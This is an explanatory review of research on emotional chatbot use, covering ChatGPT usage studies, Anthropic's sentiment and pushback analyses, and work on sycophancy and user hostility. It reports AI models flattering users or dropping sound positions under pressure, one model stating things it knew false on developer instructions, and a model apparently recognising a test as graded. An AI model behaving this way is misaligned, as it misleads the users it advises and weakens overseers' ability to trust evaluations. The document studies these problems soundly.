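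The researchers looked for affective cues, which are signs of emotion in an exchange, such as a request for comfort. Power users' conversations contained every type of cue more often than the control group's, and some types, such as the chatbot's use of pet names, more than twice as often. The two groups differed less in a survey that drew 4,076 responses. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. The survey may have missed many of the people it was meant to reach, because it appeared only on the ChatGPT website, while voice mode was at first available only on mobile devices.

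The researchers calculated how often each type of cue appeared in each person's conversations for the roughly 6,000 power users who wrote mostly in English. For most types, most users had the cue in fewer than 1% of their conversations or in none. Cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. The researchers ranked users separately for each cue, so the people who most often sought support were not necessarily the ones ChatGPT most often called by a pet name.

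The researchers then looked for change over three months by calculating the share of each user's daily conversations that contained a given cue and fitting a straight line to those shares. About half of the users were active on at least 14 days. Among them, most lines were flat or falling, and a small number rose, meaning that the cue became more common in those users' conversations.

This is some evidence against the idea that heavy use usually becomes more emotional. However, people entered the group on a day of unusually heavy use, so any increase before that day is missing, and some decline afterwards would be likely even if nothing important had changed. The share of a user's conversations that are emotional can also fall while the number rises. If a user goes from two emotional conversations out of four to five out of twenty, the share falls from 50% to 25%, but the number more than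 doubles.

With thousands of users and irregular daily data, some lines will rise by chance. Phang and colleagues also had too little information about users' lives to tell whether a real increase came from the chatbot's behaviour or from an event such as a bereavement.

### The 28-day trial

An experiment can separate some of these causes. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial that accompanied the traffic study. The trial recruited 2,539 people, and 981 completed it. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days.

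The researchers randomly assigned each participant a way of communicating with ChatGPT and a type of topic. Participants used text, a formal and distant voice, or an "engaging" voice instructed to express feelings and reflect the user's emotions. Each day, some received a personal prompt, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, some received an impersonal one, and the rest chose their own topics. This produced nine groups of about 109 people each. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic (compulsive or excessive) use.

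On average, participants finished the month slightly less lonely, but they socialised slightly less. Neither change shows an effect of ChatGPT, because every group used it. Holidays or the season could have caused both.

At equal amounts of use, people who spoke to ChatGPT were slightly less lonely and slightly less dependent on it than people who typed. These advantages shrank with longer use. Among people who used ChatGPT for longer each day, those with the formal voice socialised less and reported more problematic use than those who typed. Participants given personal prompts ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot.

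Even these comparisons are not purely experimental, because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the formal voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Someone who used the chatbot for six minutes a day was therefore typical of the engaging-voice group but keener than most of the text group, so comparing people with equal use means comparing somewhat different kinds of people.

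In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations from ordinary ChatGPT use, most affective cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, where the researchers decided who used voice, they found no clear evidence that voice produced more cues. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, which would help explain the difference in ordinary use.

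ChatGPT showed more affection and other emotional cues with the engaging voice than with the formal one, but users did not clearly do the same. This is some evidence against a simple version of the chatbot-driven account, in which a warmer chatbot soon makes its users more emotional. It is weak evidence about delusions or severe distress, because most participants chatted for only a few minutes a day and many discussed topics the researchers had set.

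### Why the link between heavy use and loneliness is a correlation

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialised less, and reported more dependence and problematic use. This is probably the trial's best-known result, but the researchers did not randomise how long people used ChatGPT. They set a minimum, and participants chose how much longer to spend. Average daily use ranged from about 1 minute to nearly 28.

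Heavy use of ChatGPT may have replaced time with friends. Longer use went with a larger fall in socialising (a correlation of −0.217), which fits this explanation but accounts for less than 5% of the variation between participants. People with few friends may also have turned to ChatGPT more. There is some support for this, since people who socialised less at the start went on to use it slightly more (−0.09). A break-up during the month may also have made someone both lonelier and more talkative.

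Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's loneliness and socialising at the start. Those initial differences are therefore less likely to explain the result, but events during the month could still have affected it. A trial that randomly assigned people to 5 or 30 minutes of chatbot use a day would be a much better test, particularly if a third group used no chatbot.

### How an average can hide a small group

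Suppose 90% of users have affective cues in 0.5% of their conversations and the other 10% have them in 40%. The average is about 4.5%, which is far from the rate in either group. Average changes can be even more misleading. If 980 people improve by 0.05 points on a loneliness scale and 20 people get worse by a full point, the average still shows an improvement.

In the trial, too, average socialising changed only slightly, but among the heaviest users it fell significantly, while dependence and problematic use rose. OpenAI's figures show that teenagers' time on ChatGPT is similarly uneven. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) also reports that just under 2% chat for more than three hours straight. Even if 2% did so every day, those three hours would add only 3.6 minutes to the daily average.

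Anthropic's figure of 2.9% has the same limitation. The sample contains barely more than one affective conversation per user, so the figure cannot separate people who had a single emotional conversation from those who rely on Claude every night.

Small samples may not include rare users at all. Larger samples make them easier to find, but an average over everyone will still hide them. At OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.07%, a trial of 981 people would include, on average, fewer than one person with signs of psychosis or mania. Researchers who want to study such people have to seek them out, as Moore and colleagues did.

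## Does the user's mood improve as the conversation goes on?

In Anthropic's 2025 study, users' wording became slightly more positive between the start and end of emotional conversations with Claude. Anthropic took this as a sign that Claude "doesn't reinforce or amplify negative patterns", which would count against the feedback-loop account, at least for ordinary distress. The change is probably real, but wording can become more positive for several reasons unrelated to the chatbot, and in some conversations a more positive tone is a bad sign.

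### How Anthropic measured the change

The conversations came from 13 days in April 2025. For this analysis, Anthropic kept only those with at least six user messages, so that there was enough text to compare. A small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated the user's wording on the five-point sentiment scale. The researchers converted the ratings to numbers from -1 to +1, in steps of 0.5, and compared the first three user messages with the last three.

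This comparison covers everything the user wrote if they sent six messages, but leaves out the middle 54 if they sent 60. A user who despaired halfway through a long conversation and then recovered would therefore show no change.

Average sentiment rose in all four types of conversation that Anthropic examined: coaching, counselling, companionship and interpersonal advice. Anthropic describes the rise as slight. In individual conversations, the changes leaned slightly positive, but no change was the most common result and large swings in either direction were uncommon.

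A slight average rise can come about in very different ways. The table shows three invented sets of 100 conversations, with each conversation rated once for its opening messages and once for its closing messages. In all three sets, the average rise is 0.05, or a tenth of a step.

| Pattern | No change | More positive | More negative | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most stay the same | 70 | 20, by one step | 10, by one step | +0.05 |
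| Two opposite groups | 25 | 40, by two steps | 35, by two steps | +0.05 |
| One severe decline | 68 | 22, by one step | 9 by one step, 1 by three steps | +0.05 |

Anthropic looked at the full distribution to rule out the second pattern, and the single peak does so. The peak cannot rule out the third pattern, which would look almost the same as the first in a chart. The study therefore provides good evidence that no large group of users sounded much worse by the end, but little evidence about a group as small as one in a hundred.

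### Why wording can improve without the chatbot's help

Users usually begin by describing their problem. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that users may then discuss it in more neutral language, which would raise the score by itself. The classifier's instructions add to this effect by making "neutral" the default for messages without clear signs of emotion. A user who writes "My sister hasn't spoken to me since the funeral and it's breaking my heart" and then "Should I call her or write?" would go from negative to neutral, even if they are just as sad as before.

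A second explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low or high measurements to be followed by more typical ones. People are more likely to write to a chatbot about their feelings when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel somewhat better later anyway. Classifier errors have the same effect, because if the classifier happens to rate an opening too low, it will probably rate the ending higher.

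If users' sentiment is regressing to the mean or their language is becoming more neutral, conversations that start happily should become less positive. Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*. They had 334 people talk to a GPT-4 chatbot for about five minutes on each of three assigned topics, which ranged from gratitude to depression. GPT-4 rated the sentiment of each message from 0 to 10. Users' sentiment rose by about 0.9 points per exchange on negative topics and fell by about 0.4 on positive ones.

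Heffner and colleagues think users discussing negative topics gradually adopted the chatbot's more positive tone. That does not explain why users' sentiment fell on positive topics, where the chatbot's tone barely changed. However, the chatbot's sentiment helped predict the sentiment of the user's next message, even after the researchers accounted for the user's previous one. The chatbot's tone may therefore have had some influence on users, although the topic could have affected both the user and the chatbot.

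*Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) also found mood shifts in both directions when a chatbot commented on users' posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Users whose posts were negative often sounded neutral or positive after the chatbot's reply, while some whose posts were positive became angry or frustrated. The researchers suggest that the chatbot may have soothed the first group and provoked the second. Regression to the mean would produce some of both changes even if the replies had no effect.

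Users' own mood ratings suggest that regression to the mean doesn't fully explain the improvement. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) describes a two-week study of PAIR, a companion chatbot that runs on Claude Opus 4.8. Nineteen adults had a total of 1,093 short guided conversations and rated how pleasant they felt before and after each one on a nine-point scale. Ratings that started at 4 or below rose by an average of 1.34 points, while those that started at 7 or above fell by only 0.11.

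Regression to the mean alone should have pulled the high ratings down by much more than that. It should also have left the overall average about the same, if people's moods were typical when they started. Instead, the average rose by about half a point. PAIR may have helped, but participants may also have felt they ought to report an improvement after a conversation designed to produce one. The study had no control group that could separate these explanations.

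The six-message minimum is also a problem because it excludes people who leave early. Someone who finds Claude's first reply cold may close the window after two messages. If many users did this, the remaining conversations would look better than the full set. The bias could also go in the opposite direction, since a user who is comforted by the first reply has little reason to send five more messages. Anthropic's published results do not show which group is larger.

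Finally, people tend to be polite when they say goodbye. A user who writes "Thanks, that really helps" may feel better or may just have good manners. One such message makes up a third of the closing text that Anthropic compared.

A small rise in sentiment at the end also appears in chats that have little to do with emotional support. *Analysis of Student-LLM Interaction in a Software Engineering Project* (2025) tracked the sentiment of students who used a language model for programming. They started out fairly positive, became more negative as they struggled with errors, and sounded slightly more positive at the end. The researchers attribute this rise to a sense of resolution, which is plausible because some students had just fixed their bugs, though students thanking the model could produce the same rise. The longer decline before it shows that chats do not always become more positive.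 Unlike people who seek emotional support, who usually start with a problem, these students ran into theirs during the chat.

### What would have happened without Claude?

Whether Claude reinforces negative feelings depends on how users would have felt without it. Suppose their sentiment rises by 0.05 during a conversation with Claude but would have risen by 0.10 if they had written in a diary instead. Claude would then have slowed their recovery, but Anthropic's chart would still show an improvement of 0.05.

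Heffner and colleagues compared the chatbot with writing alone by having a second group of 193 people write short journal entries on the same topics. People reported more happiness after chatting than after journaling on nine of the twelve topics, and the difference was largest for the most negative topics. The two groups' first messages were similar in length and tone, which suggests that they approached the topics in much the same way.

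The comparison still has weaknesses. The researchers do not say that they assigned people to the groups at random, and the chatbot users were on average almost eight years older than the journal writers. Journal writers also rated their happiness after only about a minute on a topic such as guilt, while chatbot users had about five minutes to move on from the painful part. Five minutes of journaling, or of talking to a friend, might have narrowed the gap.

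*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared two styles of chatbot over a month. Participants rated their mood immediately before and after each conversation. A chatbot that sought a relationship with the user improved mood by about 2.5 percentage points more than one that avoided it. This is better evidence that a chatbot's behaviour affects mood, because both groups were talking to a chatbot. But the benefit shrank with repeated use, and the relationship-seeking chatbot did not lead to better wellbeing after a month.

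### When a more positive score is a bad sign

Anthropic's classifier rates only tone, so under its instructions "I feel such peace thinking about death" counts as positive. This rule is sensible because without it the classifier might rate every conversation about bereavement as negative, even when the mourner finds some comfort.

Under this rule, the classifier can also mistake a worsening crisis for an improvement. If a user begins by writing that they cannot bear another day and ends by writing that they have made a decision and feel calm, the score could rise from -1 to +0.5, close to the largest possible increase. The user may be calm because the crisis has passed or because they have decided to end their life.

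Grandiose beliefs can have the same effect. A user who starts out feeling like a failure and ends up overjoyed because they believe they have overturned modern physics would also count as improved. So would someone in a manic episode whose excitement grew with each reply.

Such conversations are probably too rare to change Anthropic's averages much, and a conversation can go badly wrong without any fall in sentiment. Anthropic acknowledges part of this risk, warning that conversations with little pushback could entrench a user's outlook "whether positive or negative". It also left delusions, conspiracy theories and extreme patterns of use out of the study. Its reassurance therefore applies to common negative feelings such as sadness and frustration, not to the delusional spirals in the lawsuits and donated logs.

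Even in ordinary conversations, people's wording is an imperfect guide to how they feel. In the PAIR study, Claude's estimates of how pleasant people felt correlated at 0.67 with their own ratings and accounted for about 45% of the variation. For arousal, meaning how calm or activated people felt, the correlation was only 0.24, or about 6% of the variation. That is a serious weakness when trying to tell whether someone is at peace or highly agitated. Anthropic's classifier was a much older and smaller model and lacked the personal background that PAIR collected.

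Some participants also changed how they wrote in response to PAIR. One softened her wording because PAIR kept exaggerating her emotions. In a chat log, her softer wording would look like an improvement in mood, although she had only adapted to the chatbot.

These errors can also make the chatbot look less helpful than it was. On average, Claude rated people's mood about 0.2 points too high before the conversation and 0.1 points too low afterwards, so it detected only about a third of the improvement that participants reported. A different classifier might make different mistakes, but the small rise Anthropic found could understate the improvement among people who really did feel better.

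### How distress falls in human crisis chats

Crisis Text Line is a non-profit whose trained volunteers text with people in distress. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EMPATH*, analysed 2,478 of its conversations about grief, all with people who identified as Black or African American. A language model gave each message one of 37 emotion labels, such as "hopeless" or "gratitude", and the researchers grouped these as positive, negative or neutral. About 91% of the conversations began with a negative message from the texter, and 71% ended with a positive one.

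This change is much larger than the one in Claude's conversations, but it does not show that human volunteers are better at helping people. The texters were in crisis, so they had much more room to improve. Many of Anthropic's users wanted advice about careers or relationships and may have sounded neutral from the start.

The texters voiced some hope, often returned to despair, and then became hopeful again, so their distress did not fall steadily. After a negative message, the texter's next message was also negative 84% of the time and positive 15%. After a positive message, the next was negative 32% of the time.

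If these rates applied throughout a conversation, the share of positive messages would settle at about 31%, but 71% of final messages were positive. Some texters may have recovered late in the conversation. But gratitude was a common final label, and people tend to thank a volunteer who has spent an hour with them whether or not they feel better. The last three messages of a Claude conversation may also express thanks rather than a better mood.

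The selection of conversations may also make the outcomes look better than they were. Gong and colleagues identified Black texters from an optional survey after the conversation, and people who broke off in distress were probably less likely to complete it. Some of the apparent persistence of distress could also come from the classifier, whose labels changed less often from turn to turn when it was given the preceding messages as context than when it was given each message alone.

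Gong and colleagues also sorted the conversations by how distress changed over time and found five patterns, each accounting for about a fifth of the total. In one, distress fell early. In others, it fell late or declined steadily from a high level, and in one it stayed high to the end. Anthropic's comparison of the first and last messages would miss most of these differences, because it would give the same score to a user who felt better after the second reply and one who felt better only after the thirtieth.

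Sentiment can also fall during good support. When volunteers asked a question, the texter's next message showed slightly more distress on average. Gong and colleagues suggest that questions lead people to say more about what is wrong, which may be necessary before they can feel better. If a chatbot only offered reassurance instead of asking such questions, its users might sound more positive but reveal less.

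### Anger that ends in resignation

A more neutral tone can also mean the user has given up. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models play difficult users in morally sensitive conversations with five chatbots. The simulated users became angrier and more disgusted until about the third or fourth message. In the fifth and sixth, their language became more neutral, which the researchers interpret as disengagement or resignation.

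Deng and colleagues instructed the simulated users to become more confrontational and then show fatigue or moral disengagement, so this pattern is weak evidence of how real people behave. Without these instructions, the simulated users' emotions hardly changed over the conversation.

However, the simulation shows a weakness in sentiment scores. Neutral ranks above negative, so a user who goes from "You're not listening to me" to "Fine, forget it" would probably move up a step on Anthropic's scale. A user who had calmed down and accepted the chatbot's advice could move up by the same amount. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to check whether the user got what they wanted or whether they used the chatbot again.

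### Emotional mirroring in companion apps

*Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 30,000 conversations with Replika, Character.AI and similar companion apps that users had posted on Reddit as screenshots in 2022 and 2023. The researchers used a classifier to score each message for eight emotions and compared each user message with the chatbot's reply.

The chatbots tended to express the same emotions as their users. Replies to unusually angry or sad messages were angrier or sadder than the chatbots' average. Chu and colleagues call this amplification, although their figures suggest that the chatbots only partly matched their users. A one-point increase in the user's sadness went with an increase of only 0.17 points in the chatbot's. The increase was 0.11 points for anger and 0.33 for joy. Classifier errors probably make these numbers too low, but the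 numbers are not evidence that the replies were more emotional than the messages that prompted them.

The chatbots also echoed joy about twice as strongly as sadness and three times as strongly as anger. If users respond to a chatbot's tone, this difference would tend to make conversations more positive. That shift could comfort a sad user, but it could also encourage someone whose excitement was already out of control.

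For seven of the eight emotions, users expressed the emotion strongly first more often than chatbots did. But people tend to share exchanges that are funny, touching or shocking, and the typical screenshot contained only five messages. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that users and chatbots might influence each other more in longer conversations.

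## How often does either side push back, and what follows?

Sentiment scores do not show whether anyone disagreed. If a chatbot only sympathises with a user's false accusation, the user may end the conversation happier and more certain that the accusation is true. Some studies therefore look for pushback. Assistant pushback, in which the chatbot challenges something the user says or declines a request, may interrupt an escalation. User pushback, in which the user disputes or criticises the chatbot's answer, may eventually lead the chatbot to drop a justified objection.

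### How often Claude objects

In its 2025 study, Anthropic found that Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of coaching, counselling, companionship and interpersonal advice conversations. In coaching, it often did so when users wanted dangerous weight-loss advice. In counselling, it usually did so when users expressed an intention to kill or harm themselves, or asked for therapy or a diagnosis, which Claude cannot provide. Anthropic sees a benefit in the low rate, because people can discuss painful subjects without fear of judgment, but also a risk that they will get used to "endless empathy" that other people rarely offer.

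The pushback label covers refusals as well as challenges, and a refusal to give a diagnosis is weak evidence that Claude questions distorted beliefs. Most pushback concerned safety or Anthropic's policies, so Claude probably disputed users' accounts of events in far fewer than 10% of conversations.

The single label per conversation also doesn't show whether Claude stuck to its objection. Suppose Claude doubts in its third reply that the user's colleagues are plotting, gives way when the user insists, and agrees for the next twenty replies. That conversation gets the same "yes" as one in which Claude never gave way.

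A low rate of pushback does not show that Claude is too tolerant, since there may have been little to object to. If Claude pushes back in 8 of 100 conversations, it handled most of the relevant ones when only 10 contained something a sensible friend would challenge, but missed most of them when 40 did. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to label whether the user's messages called for a challenge, without seeing Claude's replies. Many of the conversations in Anthropic's data concerned job searches and similar everyday matters, so a low rate is not alarming in itself.

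The classifier's errors add to the uncertainty. It disagreed with Anthropic's human raters about pushback in roughly 10% of conversations, which is more than the share of supportive conversations that contained any pushback.

More pushback would not always make support better, and warm replies can include pushback. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, uses research on emotional support to distinguish empathy from agreement. On this view, good support recognises what a person feels and faces without endorsing their mistakes. A chatbot could tell the user that missing the lunch must have hurt, and add that colleagues often forget to invite someone without meaning anything by it.

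### Sycophancy in personal guidance

Anthropic's April 2026 study of personal guidance used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check each of roughly 38,000 guidance conversations for sycophancy, or excessive agreement. The classifier assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. Claude would fail, for example, if it agreed from one person's account that their partner was "definitely gaslighting" them, or endorsed a plan to quit a job the next day with nothing else arranged.

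The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations, so about 1,100 of the sycophantic conversations, a third of the total, were about relationships. Anthropic concentrated on relationships because no other domain had as many sycophantic conversations. Spirituality had fewer despite its higher rate, so it can have made up no more than about 8% of guidance conversations.

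The spirituality figure is also harder to interpret. If a user asks whether a dream was a message from a dead parent, no accepted fact determines how much agreement is too much, and a grader might wrongly count respect for the user's faith as flattery. The failures in relationship conversations were more concrete. Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, though it had heard only the user's side. It also helped people interpret ordinary friendliness as romantic interest because they asked it to.

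Anthropic highlights two patterns to explain Claude's high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations. Users pushed back in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Across all domains, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with user pushback and 9% of those without it.

Both patterns may be real, but together they explain very little of the difference. If the 18% and 9% rates held in every domain, the expected rates of sycophancy would be:

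relationships: 0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9% = 10.9%

other domains: 0.15 × 18% + 0.85 × 9% = 10.4%

So the extra pushback would add about half a percentage point. The actual gap is about 18 points, since the rate is 25% for relationships and, given 9% overall, about 7% for everything else.

Most of the gap probably has a cause other than pushback, though pushback might have a stronger effect when the subject is a relationship. If relationship conversations without pushback had the general sycophancy rate of 9%, about 85% of those with pushback would have to be sycophantic to bring the average up to 25%. Across all domains, the rate with pushback is only 18%. Another possible cause, which Anthropic also mentions, is that Claude gets only one side of the story. That could affect its first reply, before the user has had anything to dispute.

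The published rates are also slightly inconsistent. If roughly 16% of all guidance conversations include pushback, rates of 18% with pushback and 9% without it give an overall rate of about 10.4%. The stated overall rate is 9%, and rounding alone cannot explain the difference. Anthropic may have calculated the figures on slightly different sets of conversations. The discrepancy is too small to change the conclusion about relationships.

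### Did pressure produce the agreement?

Sycophancy is twice as common in conversations where users push back, which suggests that Claude gives way under pressure. Topic explains little of this gap. Relationship conversations have more of both pushback and sycophancy, but if pushback had no effect either in those conversations or in the rest, the gap would be only about one percentage point instead of the observed nine.

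Part of the doubling may come from the definition of sycophancy. One of the classifier's criteria is whether Claude maintains its position when challenged, and Claude can fail it only when a user pushes back. Conversations with pushback therefore have one more way to count as sycophantic, even if Claude is equally frank in the rest of its replies.

Sycophancy could also come first and prompt the pushback. A user might write "stop just telling me what I want to hear" because Claude has been flattering them for ten messages. That message disputes Claude's answers, so a conversation-level label would record both user pushback and sycophancy, but not their order.

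Length is another possible cause of both, since longer conversations tend to have more of every label. Suppose users push back in 2% of exchanges and Claude is sycophantic in 1%, with no connection between the two. The table shows the result if 80% of conversations have five exchanges and 20% have thirty.

| Invented conversations | Share of all conversations | Contain user pushback | Contain sycophancy |
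|---|---|---|---|
| Five exchanges | 80% | 10% | 5% |
| Thirty exchanges | 20% | 45% | 26% |

In this example, sycophancy appears in 16% of conversations with user pushback and 8% of those without. That is close to Anthropic's result, even though pushback has no effect here. Comparing conversations of similar length would test this explanation. A better test would use labels for each message to compare how often Claude's next reply abandons a sound position after the user objects with how often it does so when the user has not objected.

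In an experiment, the researcher decides when the objection comes, so the order of events is clear. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Laban and colleagues in which chatbots reversed their answers about 46% of the time when asked "are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by an average of 17%. The question contains no new evidence, so pressure alone can change an answer.

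The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three small open models on multiple-choice questions, with objections that gave no argument. On the questions that passed the researchers' screening, these objections changed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers 38.6% of the time, Mistral-7B-Instruct's 10.7%, and Gemma-2-9B's 0.8%. A result for one chatbot therefore does not reliably predict the result for another, and all three models are much weaker than current Claude models.

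These questions have correct answers, but users who ask for guidance are often right to object. If someone writes "you've misunderstood, she apologised the next day", Claude should change its view. *FIGS* criticises an earlier test for counting every changed answer after a scripted rebuttal as sycophancy, because this confused justified changes with giving in. Anthropic's classifier has to make the same distinction about private events it cannot check.

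Counting only whether the chatbot kept or changed its answer also loses information. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* points out that a chatbot that keeps its answer while apologising gets the same label as one that keeps it and argues back. A user might take the apology as partial agreement.

A changed answer does not necessarily mean that the model's reasoning changed. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) applied eight turns of pressure to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In the models that reasoned well, the most common failure was a correct chain of reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. Someone who read only the answers might conclude that the user had convinced the model, although its written reasoning still supported the original answer.

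Together, the experiments make it plausible that pressure caused some of the sycophancy in Anthropic's data, but they do not show how much.

### Testing a new model on conversations that had gone wrong

Anthropic used its findings to train two new models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers identified kinds of pushback that tended to draw sycophantic replies, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. They used these patterns to build artificial conversations about relationships and had Claude write two replies to each. A separate copy of Claude then graded how well the replies followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave.

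Anthropic measured the result with what it calls a stress test. It took real guidance conversations in which older Claude models had been sycophantic, all shared by users through the feedback button. It gave the new model part of each conversation, presented the older model's replies as the new model's own, and graded what the new model wrote next. The test is demanding because Claude tends to stay consistent with its earlier messages. Anthropic had previously used the same method for conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles.

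Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had changed its answer back and forth when the user pushed back. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts were not clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. In another conversation, a user asked for an estimate of their intelligence based on their writing. Sonnet 4.6 flattered them, while Mythos Preview declined because it had too little information.

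The halved rate is good evidence that Opus 4.7 recovers better from a bad start. It does not mean that sycophancy in ordinary relationship conversations fell from 25% to 12.5%, because most of those do not begin with a sycophantic Claude. The test may also favour the new model because it consists of situations in which its predecessors failed, so a model with as many weaknesses elsewhere could still score better.

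Anthropic makes no causal claim about the training data, since many other things changed between the two models. Isolating the data's effect would require training two versions of Opus 4.7 that differed only in whether they saw the artificial relationship conversations. Sycophancy also fell in domains that this data did not cover. Anthropic describes this as the improvement generalising from relationships to other topics, such as money or health, but an unrelated change that made the whole model less sycophantic could also have caused a drop in every domain.

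A grader that shares the chatbot's biases is also a bigger problem here, because Claude judged both the replies during training and the final results. Training could therefore leave subtle flattery untouched, or even encourage it, while the measured rate falls.

### Results for later Claude models

Anthropic has reported further improvements since then, but with a different test. In its automated audit, one AI model sets up the scenario and plays the user, and another scores the tested model's replies. Anthropic found that sycophancy was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that replies became slightly more likely to be too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, which can make a chatbot less pleasant to confide in.

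Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that the model misled users, including through sycophancy, no more often than recent models on nearly every measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports less sycophancy than in earlier models. However, Mythos 5.1 scored worse than Mythos 5 on warmth and on avoiding discouraging or moralising replies. It was also more likely than other recent Claude models to state things it had identified as false when a developer's instructions called for it.

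None of this shows whether the 25% rate for relationships has changed. The September audit used about 2,100 scenarios, many about misuse or computer tasks, and scored every conversation for sycophancy, whatever its subject. Anthropic cautions that such scores are mainly useful for comparing models. It also says the audit has limited coverage of very long interactions, in which a user has the most time to pressure a model into agreeing.

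Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. In one scenario, a simulated user became heavily dependent on an early version of Mythos 5.1 over many imagined months. The model handled this well, declining to make major life decisions for the user and repeatedly recommending friends, family and a therapist. But Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and its output described the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. This does not show that the model would have treated a real user worse, but it makes real conversations, like those in the stress test, more valuable as evidence.

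### When an apology precedes hostility

The audit's definition of sycophancy includes excessive "contrition" as well as praise and agreement. A chatbot that apologises whenever a user complains may placate them without fixing the problem. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, examined what users wrote next. Their study, unlike the guidance study, used labels for individual messages, so they knew which came first.

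The researchers used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations from 2023, most of them from a website where people compare chatbots. The English part contains 777,453 conversations with 25 models. They searched users' messages for insults, threats, profanity and attempts to override the chatbot's rules, and the chatbots' replies for apologies. They paired each reply with the user message that followed it, which gave about 721,000 pairs.

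Users' messages were flagged as hostile after 3.16% of replies with an apology and 1.66% of other replies. The odds of hostility were 1.94 times as high after an apology. Adjusting for refusals, reply length and the reply's position in the conversation lowered this ratio to 1.56, and also adjusting for whether the user's previous message was hostile lowered it to 1.25. Much of the original association therefore reflects users who were already hostile and stayed that way.

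The obvious explanation for the rest is an earlier mistake by the chatbot. Suppose a user has said twice that her father is dead, and the chatbot again suggests that she call him. She corrects it, it apologises, and its next suggestion is just as bad. If she then insults it, the errors are a better explanation than the apology. Zeng and colleagues did not measure the quality of the chatbot's answers, so they could not separate the effect of errors from that of apologies. The association remained when they excluded either refusals or conversations with attempts to override the chatbot's rules, but neither exclusion removes ordinary mistakes.

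Zeng and colleagues suggest that chatbots learn to apologise instead of solving the problem, which frustrates users. In a sample of 60 replies flagged as apologies, 53 actually were apologies, and more than half of those also refused the request or gave no real answer. This fits their suggestion, but also the simpler explanation that users dislike not getting an answer, with or without an apology. Refusals were at least as strongly associated with subsequent hostility as apologies were.

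"Hostility" is also a loose description of what the word search found. In an audit, only about 40% of its flags were correct. Keeping only the more accurate categories made the association with apologies slightly stronger, but those categories include demands for sexual content and attempts to get around safety rules. Someone who responds to "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" by trying another workaround is persistent but not necessarily angry.

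Comparing whole models gives the opposite result. Models that apologised more often tended to receive less hostility after their replies, with a correlation of −0.47 across 24 models. Zeng and colleagues think that more carefully trained models apologise politely, frustrate people less and attract calmer users. Neither this correlation nor the pattern in consecutive messages shows whether apologies soothe or provoke users. That would require an experiment that randomly varies whether the chatbot apologises after the same mistake.

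Messages with insults, threats or profanity also became more common as conversations went on. Among conversations with at least twelve user messages, the share of messages flagged rose from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth. Both figures come from the same conversations, so calmer users leaving early cannot explain the rise. It could reflect growing frustration, although many of the flags are false alarms, especially for profanity. The users were mostly testing chatbots, often by trying to break the chatbots' rules, so someone seeking comfort might respond to an apology quite differently.

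## Which kinds of distortion grow over a conversation?

Insults and threats became more common as the LMSYS conversations went on, and a user's false beliefs can build up in the same way. The January 2026 disempowerment study by Sharma and colleagues, also presented at the machine learning conference ICML, is the largest study of which problems grow this way. It covers about 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 and examines distortion of users' beliefs, value judgments and actions. Distorted beliefs usually got worse during the conversation, while users who relied on Claude for moral verdicts or decisions usually did so to about the same extent throughout.

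### What counts as disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. By values they mean lasting principles rather than passing preferences. In one of their examples, a person is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince the person that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure them into putting economic needs first when they don't really believe those needs should come first. It could also draft a public comment that misstates their view, and they could submit it because they are short of time.

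Losing a skill does not by itself count as distortion. Someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars still sees the world accurately and can act on their values.

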